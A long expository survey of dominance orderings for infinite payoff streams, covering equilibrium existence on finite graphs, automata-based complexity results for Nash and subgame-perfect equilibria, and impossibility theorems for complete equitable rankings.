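| 10th | 10 | 2,048 | no. 10 | 4,082 |

Suppose the choices come at 1/2 minute, 3/4 minute, 7/8 minute and so on, so that all of them are over after one minute. An agent who always takes one bill ends up with infinitely many bills, while an agent who always takes many ends up with none, because for every bill there was a choice at which the bank destroyed it. Yet the second agent gained more at every choice and was further ahead after each one.

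The same problem arises without the huge payments. García Fronti (2008), in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describes a version in which the agent takes three bills and returns one. The gains are 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 1, 1, …, so the option that leaves the agent with nothing is better by dominance, discounting, averages and overtaking.

García Fronti also reports two objections. Machina argued that the rules don't determine what the agent has after one minute, and Pulier argued that the infinite sum of gains is not well defined. According to García Fronti, Barrett and Arntzenius reply in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that the result depends on the path of each bill, not on any sum. Every bill has a definite path, and under the second option every path ends back at the bank.

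Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, rejects the puzzle's setup. He argues that if tasks are done one at a time, an agent can have none left only after having exactly one left, which never happens with infinitely many tasks. On his argument, the agent never reaches the end of the series, and taking many bills is the better option. Defenders of the puzzle would reply that only a finite series has to pass through a stage with one task left, since an infinite series of tasks has no last one.

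Whether one payoff stream is better than another depends on what the agent wants the money for. If the agent spends each gain as it arrives, 2, 2, 2, … is better than 1, 1, 1, …. If only the bills left after one minute matter, the gain at each choice is the wrong measure of payoff, so comparing streams of these gains cannot show which option is better.

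## Does an equilibrium exist, and can it be computed?

Every finite graph with fixed payoffs has a stationary plan that is undominated from every node, under both strict and Pareto dominance. This follows from a theorem in Le Roux's graph paper that also covers many other orderings. An equilibrium also exists when players have different payoffs and compare streams by dominance, but it may not exist if they compare long-run averages.

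### One ordering at every node

In Le Roux's setting, each arc carries one payoff and the same ordering applies at every node. There may be one player, or several who always receive the same amount. A stationary strategy is an equilibrium if, for each node, no other path starting at that node gives a stream preferred to the one the strategy produces. The other path may depart from the strategy at several nodes.

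Such an equilibrium exists on every finite graph if the ordering is contained in one that meets three conditions:

- Incomparability is transitive.
- Removing a common start from two streams preserves their ranking.
- If putting a finite opening u in front of a stream x improves it, then repeating u forever is not worse than x.

One ordering contains another if it includes all of the other's rankings, and possibly more. Any equilibrium under the larger ordering is then also an equilibrium under the smaller one.

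Le Roux calls the third condition "subcontinuity". Suppose a player wants to receive a single payoff of 1 as late as possible, but ranks never receiving it as the worst result. Two nodes are joined in a circle by arcs that pay 0, and each also has an exit that pays 1 and leads to 0s forever. If the plan is to exit at a node, the player there gets 1, 0, 0, 0, …, but would rather move to the other node and exit there, which gives 0, 1, 0, 0, …. If the plan never exits, the player gets only 0s and would rather exit. So none of the four stationary plans is an equilibrium. The ordering breaks subcontinuity because an extra 0 at the start is an improvement, but endless 0s are the worst result.

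Bruyère and Raskin describe a one-player game with a loop and an exit in which going around the loop once more before exiting is always better, so no strategy is best, even if the player can use memory.

The second condition excludes a rule that looks harmless. Suppose a player compares the highest payoffs that two streams ever contain and, if these are equal, the lowest. The graph has nodes P and Q, and only P offers a choice:

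| Arc | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Stay at P | 1 |
| Go from P to Q | 0 |
| Return from Q to P | 2 |

Starting from P, the player compares 1, 1, 1, … with 0, 2, 0, 2, … and prefers to leave P, because the second stream's highest payoff is 2 rather than 1. Starting from Q, the player compares 2, 1, 1, 1, … with 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Both have a highest payoff of 2, so the player compares their lowest payoffs, 1 and 0, and prefers to stay at P. Whichever arc the plan uses at P, the player would therefore prefer the other when starting from one of the two nodes. Le Roux uses these streams to show that the rule can't guarantee an equilibrium.

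Ranking streams by their highest payoff alone would meet all three conditions, and so would ranking them by their lowest. Combining the two causes the failure, because a shared payoff of 2 at the start can tie the streams on their highest payoff, and their lowest payoff then decides the ranking. Le Roux's order on recurring payoffs also combines the two, but it ignores every finite start, so a shared opening payoff can't create a tie.

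### Why dominance qualifies

Incomparability isn't transitive under either form of dominance. But whenever one stream dominates another in either sense, the lexicographic order also ranks it higher, and that order meets the three conditions. It ranks any two different numerical streams, and removing a common start from both doesn't change the first stage at which they differ.

For the third condition, suppose repeating u forever is worse than x. Then x has the larger payoff at the first stage where the two differ. The stream u followed by x agrees with the repeated u through at least that stage, so it first differs from x at the same stage, where x has the larger payoff. Putting u in front of x therefore makes it worse.

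Other orderings qualify in a similar way:

| Ordering | An ordering that contains it and meets the conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Strict and Pareto dominance | Lexicographic order |
| Discounted sum, limit of means, worst payoff, recurring payoffs | The ordering itself |
| Eventual dominance | Limit of means |
| Overtaking | Higher discounted sum for every d close enough to 1 |

The table applies to the repeating streams that stationary strategies produce on a finite graph.

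An ordering that ranks every pair of different streams guarantees an equilibrium on every graph if and only if it meets the second and third conditions. For orderings that leave some pairs unranked, Le Roux's necessary condition is weaker than the sufficient one. It requires only that the player's ordering be contained in some transitive ordering that never ranks a stream above itself and still ranks two streams the same way after a shared beginning is removed from both. Le Roux gives two orderings that meet this requirement but have no equilibrium on some graph. It is unclear whether the sufficient condition is stronger than it needs to be.

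The theorem also applies to computer networks, where each node chooses which neighbor will forward its traffic toward a common destination. A stable set of choices exists if the ranking of routes meets the first two conditions and a detour at the start never improves a route.

### How the proof finds a plan

Le Roux's proof builds the equilibrium one path at a time:

1. Start at a node with at least two arcs and choose a path that no other path from there beats. Follow it until some path from the current node beats what remains, then switch to an unbeaten path that improves on it. Stop when the path closes a loop.
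2. At each node on the finished path, delete the arcs that the path doesn't use.
3. Repeat on the smaller graph until every node has one arc left.

The three conditions ensure that the path from step 1 is unbeaten from each of its nodes, not just from the first. Each round deletes at least one arc, so the procedure ends.

We still have to show that the deleted arcs can't offer an improvement. Suppose a path from some other node uses a deleted arc, and let the new path be the same up to that arc but then follow the path we kept. From the node where they split, the kept path is not worse, so by the second condition the new path is not worse either. The new path is also in the smaller graph, where the plan is not worse than it. Since incomparability is transitive in the larger ordering, "not worse" is transitive too, so the plan is not worse than the path with the deleted arc.

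In Ann's earlier graph with nodes a and b, the single-deviation test accepted a plan that gave her 0, 0, 0, … when she could have had 1, 1, 1, …. Under the lexicographic order, Le Roux's procedure finds the better plan in one round. The best path from a goes to b and stays there, and staying is also best from b.

An even simpler method works for the lexicographic order. It ranks the nodes by the highest payoff available at stage 1, then repeatedly breaks ties by comparing the nodes to which the best arcs lead. Every round that changes the ranking splits a group of tied nodes, so a graph with n nodes needs at most n rounds. The resulting plan is also best among strategies with memory, because after taking the best first payoff the player faces the same kind of problem at the next node.

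This gives a quick but very impatient way to find an undominated plan. It selects 3, 0, 0, 0, … over 2, 9, 9, 9, …, although neither stream dominates the other. A player could maximize a discounted sum instead, since every discounted sum respects dominance. Different discount factors may lead to different undominated plans.

### Players with different payoffs

Le Roux's theorem doesn't apply if the players receive different payoffs, but an equilibrium still exists with discounting. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) proves that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if each node offers finitely many choices and each player's payoff depends continuously on the play. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already proved this for finitely many players.

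The proof begins with games in which finitely many moves settle all the payoffs. Backward induction finds an equilibrium in each of these games, and they can approximate any game with continuous payoffs as closely as we like. If a game with continuous payoffs had no equilibrium, some close enough approximation would have none either, which is impossible.

Every game on a finite graph has a subgame-perfect equilibrium under strict and Pareto dominance, however much the players' interests conflict. Discounted sums of bounded payoffs are continuous, so an equilibrium exists when players compare streams by discounted sum, for any discount factor. The same strategies are an equilibrium under dominance, because a player who could switch to a dominating stream would also raise their discounted sum.

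The limit of means gives no such guarantee. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns, and each can pass or stop. Once someone stops, the payoffs stay the same forever:

| Move | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either player passes | 2 at that stage | 0 at that stage |
| Ann stops | 1 from then on | 2 from then on |
| Ben stops | 0 from then on | 1 from then on |

Suppose Ann and Ben had a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the limit of means. If Ben planned never to stop after some point, Ann would pass forever to average 2. Ben would then average 0, so he would rather stop. At every point, therefore, he must plan to stop at some later stage. Ann stops just before each of those stages, because she prefers an average of 1 to 0. But then Ben does better by passing at each of them, because Ann will stop before his next planned stop and he will average 2 instead of 1. This contradicts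 his plan to stop, so no such equilibrium exists, at least without random moves. The same argument works for overtaking.

Under dominance, "Ann always passes, Ben always stops" is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At her node, Ann gets 2, 0, 0, 0, …, and stopping would give her 1, 1, 1, …. Neither stream dominates the other. Ben gets 1, 1, 1, …, and passing would give him 0 at the next stage, so passing does not dominate stopping. The limit of means ranks Ann's stream from stopping above her stream from passing, which gives her a reason to deviate.

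Adding a discount factor d shows how the equilibrium disappears as the players become more patient. If d is at most 1/2, the same stationary strategies are an equilibrium. With d = 0.9, no pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium, but strategies that depend on the stage number can be. If play starts at Ann's node, one equilibrium has Ann planning to stop at stages 1, 9, 17, … and Ben at stages 2, 10, 18, …. At stage 2, Ben would have to wait seven stages for Ann to stop, which is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, so he prefers to stop and get 1. At stage 4, the wait is only five stages and is worth about 1.18, so he passes. With d = 0.99, the same kind of equilibrium needs a cycle of 70 stages instead of 8, and the cycle grows without limit as d approaches 1.

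### Infinite trees

Game theorists also study games on infinite trees, in which each history leads to its own node and the payoff for a whole play need not come from payoffs on arcs. Even a single player may have no undominated option in these games. In the earlier example of constant streams, a player names a whole number n and receives n at every stage, so naming n + 1 is always better. Comparing the streams by discounting, averages or overtaking doesn't help, because these criteria also rank the higher number first.

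This game offers infinitely many choices at one node. Le Roux and Pauly list what can happen when each node offers only finitely many choices and the game has finitely many players:

| Payoff for a whole play | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | always | always | always |
| May jump up in the limit, but not down | always | can fail | always |
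| May jump down in the limit, but not up | can fail | can fail | always |
| Any Borel function | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The limit is a play that successive plays match for longer and longer before they differ from it. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, chosen in advance, by changing strategy alone. Borel functions are a very broad class that includes long-run averages.

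Suppose one player gets 1 − 1/n by stopping at stage n, but the payoff jumps down to 0 if the player never stops. Stopping one stage later always gives a higher payoff, so no strategy is best. But stopping at stage 1,000 gives 0.999, which is within 0.001 of any higher payoff the player could get. With bounded Borel payoffs, an approximate Nash equilibrium always exists, but an exact one may not.

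Le Roux (2018), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, identifies the pattern behind Ann and Ben's stopping game. It involves three outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Nobody stops | Ann stops | Ben stops |
| Ben | Ann stops | Ben stops | Nobody stops |

Suppose there are finitely many players and outcomes, each player ranks the outcomes without ties, and the outcome does not depend on the play in too complicated a way. (Technically, the plays with a given outcome must form a set in the "difference hierarchy" built from open sets.) Le Roux proves that every such game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no two players rank any three outcomes in this pattern.

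Without the pattern, the outcomes fall into tiers that all players rank in the same order, and within each tier any two players either agree completely or have exactly opposite rankings. Le Roux's equilibrium is also efficient from every node, meaning that no outcome still available would be better for one player without being worse for another. The result extends to rankings with ties when there are two players, but not when there are three.

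Nash equilibrium requires weaker conditions. According to Le Roux, a game with countably many outcomes and a Borel payoff rule always has a Nash equilibrium if no player has an endless chain of outcomes, each better than the last. Pareto dominance between streams allows such chains, since 0, 0, 0, … ranks below 1, 0, 0, …, which ranks below 1, 1, 0, …, and so on. But these streams approach 1, 1, 1, …, which is better than all of them. In the games where waiting is always better, by contrast, the corresponding limit is the worst outcome.

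### An automaton for dominance

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads its input one symbol at a time. To check whether stream y Pareto-dominates stream x, it can read the two payoffs for each stage together and needs only three states:

| Current state | y pays more | Equal payoffs | y pays less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | go to Ahead | stay | go to Failed |
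| Ahead | stay | stay | go to Failed |
| Failed | stay | stay | stay |

The automaton starts in Level, and y dominates x if the automaton reaches Ahead and stays there forever. For the earlier test streams C = 0, 2, 2, 2, … and D = 0, 0, 0, …, it stays in Level at stage 1, moves to Ahead at stage 2 and remains there, so C dominates D. If A = 1, 1, 1, … replaces D, the automaton moves to Failed at stage 1.

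Small changes give automata for other orderings. For the lexicographic order, the Ahead state becomes permanent. For strict dominance, two states are enough because a single tie rules out dominance. For eventual dominance, two states record whether y has the higher payoff at the current stage, and y dominates if the automaton eventually stays in the state where it does. None of these automata needs more states when the graph has more payoff levels.

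Long-run averages are harder to compare, and Bruyère and Raskin report that Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi proved finite automata can't do it in general. To see why, suppose y repeats n 1s followed by m 0s, while x repeats n 0s followed by m 1s. The average of y is higher exactly when n is larger than m. If n is larger than the number of states, the automaton must revisit a state while it reads the first n stages of a cycle. We can then add stages that take it around the same loop again and return it to that state. It therefore gives the same answer when n = m, where the averages tie, as for some larger n, where y's average is higher. The same streams show that a finite automaton can't check overtaking.

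Automata can compare the highest level to which each stream's payoffs keep returning, but they can compare discounted sums only when 1/d is a whole number, where d is the discount factor. So a stage-by-stage comparison is easier to automate than the averages and discounted sums that economists normally use, although it leaves more pairs of streams unranked.

### Finding Nash equilibria with automata

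Bruyère and Raskin study games on finite graphs in which such an automaton compares plays for each player by reading nodes instead of payoffs. Dominance fits this framework if the automaton also stores enough of each play to determine the payoff on each arc.

A play that ends in a loop is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when, for each player, the others can respond to any deviation in a way that prevents a result the deviator prefers. Checking this means solving a two-player game between the deviator and everyone else. In general, this is as hard as solving a parity game, a well-studied problem for which no fast method was known when that work began. For Pareto dominance, however, the deviator only has to get ahead at least once and never fall behind. A computer can find the positions from which this is possible by working backward through the graph, first to find where the deviator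 can stay level or ahead, and then to find where the deviator can also get ahead.

It is harder to decide whether any Nash equilibrium exists when the preferences are given by arbitrary automata. Bruyère and Raskin reduce this problem to a game in which one player builds a proposed outcome, a challenger tries deviations from it, and a partner of the first player responds to them. The deviations are hidden from the first player, who could otherwise change the proposed outcome to suit each one. Their method takes exponential time in the size of the graph and doubly exponential time in the number of players.

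In their first 2026 paper, Bruyère and colleagues show that deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers generally expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. For each player, the paper builds an automaton that accepts a play if the other players can follow it and still punish every deviation by that player. A play is a Nash outcome exactly when all these automata accept it. They can be combined into one automaton of moderate size, and an equilibrium exists exactly when this automaton accepts at least one play.

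Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is just as hard if each player must also prefer its outcome to some given play. This version is more useful for dominance, where we already know that an equilibrium exists. The method also applies to dominance, but the hardness proof uses specially designed preferences, so the problem may be easier for dominance. Whenever a suitable equilibrium exists, there is one in which every player needs only finite memory.

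In a related problem, a leader announces a strategy and the other players (the followers) then settle on a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Bruyère and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the leader has a strategy that guarantees a result better than a given play, whichever equilibrium the followers choose. This holds even with one follower. If the followers will choose the equilibrium that suits the leader, the problem is again PSPACE-complete. Checking a particular finite-memory strategy for the leader is also PSPACE-complete, whether or not the followers cooperate.

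### Finding subgame-perfect equilibria

Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, study a narrower class of preferences. A preference is "recognizable" if an automaton can sort each play on its own into one of finitely many classes, and the preference depends only on those classes. For example, a player may care only about which of three targets a play reaches. If such preferences are also strict partial orders, a Nash equilibrium always exists, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not. Their counterexample is a version of the stopping game that Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille published in 2003.

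A game between a prover and a challenger can be used to decide whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least a chosen result. The prover announces each player's result and suggests moves. The challenger can reject a move on behalf of the player who makes it. After each deviation, the prover must announce new results, and the deviator must not prefer their new result to the earlier ones. The prover has a winning strategy exactly when a suitable equilibrium exists. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, even when each player distinguishes only three results.

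Dominance usually falls outside this class. Two plays are equivalent only if they compare in the same way with every third play. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 2, and take two different streams of 0s and 1s. At some stage, one pays 0 and the other pays 1. A third stream that pays 1 at that stage and 2 at all others strictly dominates the stream that pays 0 there, but not the other. No two streams of 0s and 1s are therefore equivalent, so there are infinitely many equivalence classes.

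With two payoff levels, 0 and 1, strict dominance is recognizable because it ranks only one pair of streams, all 0s below all 1s. Pareto dominance isn't recognizable even then. For any two different streams that each pay 1 at exactly one stage, the stream that pays 0 where the second pays 1, and 1 everywhere else, dominates the first but not the second.

The two approaches also treat deviations differently. Bruyère and colleagues include the payoffs from before the deviation when they compare plays. This does not affect Pareto dominance, but under strict dominance it means that no player can gain by deviating after stage 1. Subgame perfection then adds nothing to Nash equilibrium unless players compare only the payoffs still to come.

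For automaton-defined preferences in general, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that meets a chosen minimum result. Bruyère and colleagues conjecture that none can, because such an algorithm would have to compare widely separated branches of the players' strategies. Even if they are right, the problem could be solvable for Pareto dominance, which needs only a three-state automaton to compare payoffs.

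## Can dominance be extended to a complete ranking?

It can, in many ways. For bounded payoffs, the lexicographic order and every discounted sum agree with Pareto dominance wherever it ranks two streams, and they also compare all the other pairs. But both favor early stages. Finding a complete ranking that doesn't is much harder. Three requirements are involved:

- **Respect for dominance:** if y Pareto-dominates x, then y ranks higher.
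- **Completeness:** of any two streams, either one ranks higher or they tie.
- **Equal treatment:** swapping the payoffs at two stages gives a stream that ties with the original.

Repeated swaps can reorder any finite number of stages, so equal treatment covers all such reorderings. Economists call it "finite anonymity".

Any two of the requirements are easy to meet. Discounting respects dominance and is complete, but it favors earlier stages, ranking 1, 0, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Ranking all streams as equally good is complete and treats stages equally, though Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) note in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* that it is of little practical use. To respect dominance and treat stages equally, a player can rank y at least as high as x whenever some reordering of finitely many stages of x gives a stream that is no higher than y at any stage. This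 is the Suppes grading principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes. It ranks 2, 0, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 0, …, a pair that dominance leaves unranked, but it doesn't rank the test streams A = 1, 1, 1, …, B = 3, 0, 3, 0, … and C = 0, 2, 2, 2, … against one another.

### How discounting follows from other conditions

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Koopmans asked what a numerical score for endless streams must look like. He didn't assume that people prefer early payoffs. His main conditions were:

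- Continuity: small changes in the payoffs change the score only slightly.
- Sensitivity: changing the payoff at stage 1 alone can change the score.
- Independence: how two payoffs at stage 1 compare doesn't depend on what follows, and how two continuations compare doesn't depend on stage 1.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same payoff at stage 1, deleting it and moving everything else one stage earlier doesn't change their ranking.

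Koopmans proved that if a best and a worst stream exist, these conditions imply impatience for broad classes of streams. With a stronger independence condition, the score must be a discounted sum of some function of the payoffs.

The role of stationarity is easiest to see if we assume that the score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …. Putting the same payoff in front of two streams gives their original payoffs the weights w₂, w₃, w₄, … instead of w₁, w₂, w₃, …. Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same in every case, so the new weights must be proportional to the old ones, which means each weight is the previous one times some constant d. The weights must also have a finite total, so d is below 1. Otherwise, a small gain at every stage would change the score by an infinite amount.

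### Continuity and equal treatment

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, continued this work and turned equal treatment into a formal condition. In its strongest form, the condition lets a player reorder infinitely many stages at once, and this contradicts dominance even without completeness. Compare these streams:

- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Each stream contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can reorder the stages of one to get the other. Strong equal treatment therefore requires a tie, but the lower stream on the list Pareto-dominates the upper one.

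Limiting equal treatment to finite reorderings avoids this contradiction. But Diamond showed that the limited version still conflicts with dominance if the ranking must also be continuous. The conflict is easy to see if two streams count as close when they agree for a long time from the start. By dominance, 1, 0, 0, 0, … ranks above 0, 0, 0, …. By equal treatment, it ties with 0, 1, 0, 0, …, with 0, 0, 1, 0, …, and so on. These streams get closer and closer to 0, 0, 0, …, so by continuity 1, 0, 0, 0, … can't rank above 0, 0, 0, ….

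Diamond also considered a weaker form of continuity, in which the distance between two streams is their largest difference at any single stage. The streams in the last example don't approach 0, 0, 0, … in this sense, since each is a distance of 1 away. But if payoffs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, a ranking with this kind of continuity gives each stream a numerical score. As c rises from 0 to 1, the constant stream c, c, c, … goes from the worst stream to the best. By continuity, it ties with any given stream x at some value of c, and by dominance at only one. That value is x's score. So if no score can respect dominance and treat stages equally, no ranking with this kind of continuity can either.

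### Why no numerical score works

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such score exists, even if every payoff is 0 or 1 and the score need not be continuous. If one existed, there would be uncountably many non-overlapping intervals on the number line, which is impossible.

1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, and so on, and match each with a stage.
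2. For every real number r between 0 and 1, build a stream that pays 1 at the stages whose fraction is below r and 0 at all others. For r = 0.55, this gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ….
3. Improve this stream by changing its earliest 0 to a 1. The improved stream Pareto-dominates the original, so it has a higher score. Each r therefore has its own interval of scores, from that of the original stream to that of the improved one.
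4. Take a larger number s. Its original stream always scores higher than the improved stream for r.
5. The intervals for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each contains a fraction (of whole numbers, possibly negative or above 1), and no two share one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

Step 4 uses equal treatment. Suppose r = 0.55 and s = 0.58. The improved stream for 0.55 has an extra 1 at stage 3, whose fraction is 2/3. The stream for 0.58 has a 0 there, so it doesn't dominate the improved stream. But at stage 15, whose fraction is 4/7 (about 0.571), the stream for 0.58 has a 1 and the improved stream has a 0. Swapping stages 3 and 15 in the improved stream moves the extra 1 to stage 15 and leaves the score unchanged. The stream for 0.58 dominates the result because it also has a 1 at every other stage whose fraction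 lies between 0.55 and 0.58. Infinitely many fractions lie between any two real numbers, so there is always a place to move the extra 1.

### Complete rankings that nobody can construct

A ranking can be complete without a numerical score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that some complete rankings meet all three requirements. He started from the Suppes grading principle and applied a theorem that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. For a finite set of options, we can do this by ranking an unranked pair either way, adding every ranking that follows by transitivity, and repeating. There are too many pairs of infinite streams to go through one by one, so the theorem relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many arbitrary choices without a rule for making them.

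Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that the complete rankings that meet the three requirements are exactly the complete extensions of the grading principle. Under one of their further conditions, adding the same stream to two streams that differ at only finitely many stages doesn't change how they compare. The resulting rankings put y above x whenever y has a higher total over some finite opening and never has a lower payoff afterwards. C then ranks above A, since both total 2 after two stages and C has higher payoffs from there on. Another condition favors the worse-off of two stages even when the better-off stage loses more than the worse-off one gains. It leads to rankings that compare the lowest payoffs in the opening first, and these can put A and C in either order.

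Running totals show what a complete ranking might look like. Suppose we label some sets of stages "decisive", so that:

- for every set of stages, either it or the set of all other stages is decisive, but not both;
- the stages that two decisive sets have in common also form a decisive set;
- every set that leaves out only finitely many stages is decisive.

Now let y rank at least as high as x if the stages at which y's running total is not behind x's form a decisive set. This ranking is complete and respects Pareto dominance. It also treats stages equally, because swapping two payoffs in a stream doesn't affect the running total once both stages have passed. But the ranking of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … depends on which stages are decisive. The running totals are level at even stages, and the first stream is ahead at odd ones, so the streams tie if the even stages are decisive and the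 first ranks higher if the odd stages are. The three conditions don't determine which of these sets is decisive, and they leave the same choice open for infinitely many others. The axiom of choice guarantees that a suitable labeling exists but doesn't provide one.

According to *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Luc Lauwers and William Zame showed that no constructible ranking can combine equal treatment, sensitivity and completeness. A coin-toss argument similar to Zame's shows why.

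Suppose a complete ranking meets all three requirements, and a fair coin toss sets each payoff in two streams x and y, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Reordering finitely many stages never affects whether x ranks above y. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, the event that x ranks above y therefore has probability 0 or 1, if it has a probability at all. By symmetry, y is equally likely to rank above x. The two events can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and the streams almost surely tie.

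Turning over the coin for x's first stage gives a new pair with the same distribution as the old one, so the new pair almost surely ties as well. Both versions of x would then tie with y, and so with each other. But they differ only at stage 1, so dominance forbids a tie. The event "x ranks above y" therefore can't have a probability. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that events without a probability exist, so they also need it to prove that the ranking exists.

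A player on a finite graph may never face this problem. For streams that end in repeating cycles, Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit of discounted sums gives an explicit, complete ranking that respects Pareto dominance. It also treats stages equally, because the effect of swapping two stages' payoffs on the discounted sum vanishes as d approaches 1. If there are finitely many payoff levels, we can put all the repeating streams in a single list, so a numerical score exists too. The impossibility results depend on irregular streams, which can arise if players randomize or base their moves on ever longer histories.

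### Strict dominance is easier to extend

If a ranking only has to respect strict dominance and there are finitely many payoff levels, streams can be ranked by their worst payoff. This ranking doesn't depend on the order of the stages.

Several versions of dominance lie between strict and Pareto dominance. All of them require that y's payoff is never lower than x's, but they differ in how often it must be higher. For each version, the table shows which sets of two or more possible payoffs allow a score that respects that version and treats stages equally.

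| Where y must pay more | Payoff sets that allow a score |
| --- | --- |
| At every stage (strict dominance) | those with no copy of the integers |
| At all but finitely many stages | those with no copy of the integers |
| At stages whose long-run share is 100 percent | finite sets only |
| At stages whose share eventually stays above some positive level | finite sets only |
| At stages whose share keeps returning above some positive level | none |
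| At infinitely many stages | none |
| At one stage or more (Pareto dominance) | none |

When the set of possible payoffs is finite, the lower limit of the long-run average works as a score. If y never pays less than x, and pays more at a share of stages that eventually stays above 10 percent, its average is eventually higher by at least a tenth of the smallest gap between payoffs. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero proved the result for infinitely many stages in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, so a player can't escape Basu and Mitra's theorem merely by ignoring gains at finitely many stages. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) addresses the cases between that result and an explicit score that Henrik Petri found in 2019 for finite payoff sets.

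Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra found the boundary for strict dominance in 2011. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) restates the condition for a score to exist, which is that every non-empty group of possible payoffs must have a lowest or a highest member. This rules out any set that contains a copy of the integers, meaning that some of its members are ordered like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with no lowest and no highest.

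Whether a set of payoffs is allowed depends on their order, not on how many there are or how large they get. One allowed set combines 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which rise towards 1, with 3/2, 4/3, 5/4, …, which fall towards 1. Combining 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which fall towards 0, with 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, …, which rise towards 2, gives a set that isn't allowed, because it has no lowest or highest member. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 isn't allowed either.

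We can split any allowed set of payoffs into a lower part, in which every group has a lowest member, and an upper part, in which every group has a highest member. Either part may be empty. We then score a stream by its lowest payoff if it contains any payoff from the lower part, and by its highest payoff otherwise.

To check this, suppose y strictly dominates x. If both have payoffs in the lower part, then at the stage where y's payoff is lowest, x's is lower still. If neither does, then at the stage where x's payoff is highest, y's is higher still. If only one does, it must be x, and every score from the upper part is higher than any from the lower part. So y scores higher in every case.

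Complete rankings still exist beyond this boundary, but Dubey (2011) shows in *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* that any such ranking that respects strict dominance and treats stages equally is non-constructive. So for strict dominance, an explicit ranking is available in exactly the same cases as a numerical score.

Dubey and Laguzzi prove that the boundary stays the same if y may tie with x at finitely many stages. When payoffs are whole numbers with a lowest possible value, their score counts the stages at that value, and the stream with fewer ranks higher. If the counts are equal and finite, the count for the next-lowest payoff decides, and so on. If both counts are infinite, the streams tie. Among the test streams, A never contains 0, C contains it once, and B and D (0, 0, 0, …) contain it infinitely often, so A ranks first, C second, and B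 and D tie for last. The worst-payoff rule would tie B, C and D.

A countable list of benchmark profiles turns these counts into a number. A stream scores 1/2 if it ranks at least as high as the first benchmark, plus 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Some benchmark always separates two differently ranked streams, so the higher one scores more. Even infinite reorderings leave the score unchanged, and adding or removing a common start never changes how two streams compare. The ranking is still very cautious and puts 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 100, 100, 100, ….

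### Accepting the gaps

Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey responses to these conflicts. Some results identify a core ranking that every acceptable ranking must be compatible with, much as the grading principle is for Bossert and colleagues. Others develop particular criteria, such as overtaking, averages and attention to the worst-off. Anyone who wants a usable rule must either leave some pairs unranked or give up one of the other requirements.

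Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, accept that some pairs of streams will be unranked and ask how few such pairs there can be. They replace equal treatment with permutation invariance, which requires that reordering two streams in the same way, even at infinitely many stages, never changes how they compare. Pareto dominance meets this condition, but no complete ranking that respects Pareto dominance does. Amanda Askell's 2018 argument for this applies to the earlier streams x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping stages 1 and 2, stages 3 and 4, and so on exchanges x and y, so neither can rank above the other. Now let z = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If x and y tied, y would rank above z, because x Pareto-dominates z. But swapping stages 2 and 3, stages 4 and 5, and so on exchanges y and z, so z would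 also rank above y. This is a contradiction, so the player must leave x and y unranked.

Pareto dominance itself leaves many more gaps than that. To see which can be closed, Goodman and Lederman add quasi-independence, the condition that if y is at least as good as x, it remains so when both are mixed with a third stream in the same proportions. For streams that each take finitely many values, they prove that there is a largest ranking that meets all their conditions. It compares every pair of streams that any other such ranking compares, and agrees with that ranking except that it treats some pairs as ties where the other has an arbitrary strict preference.

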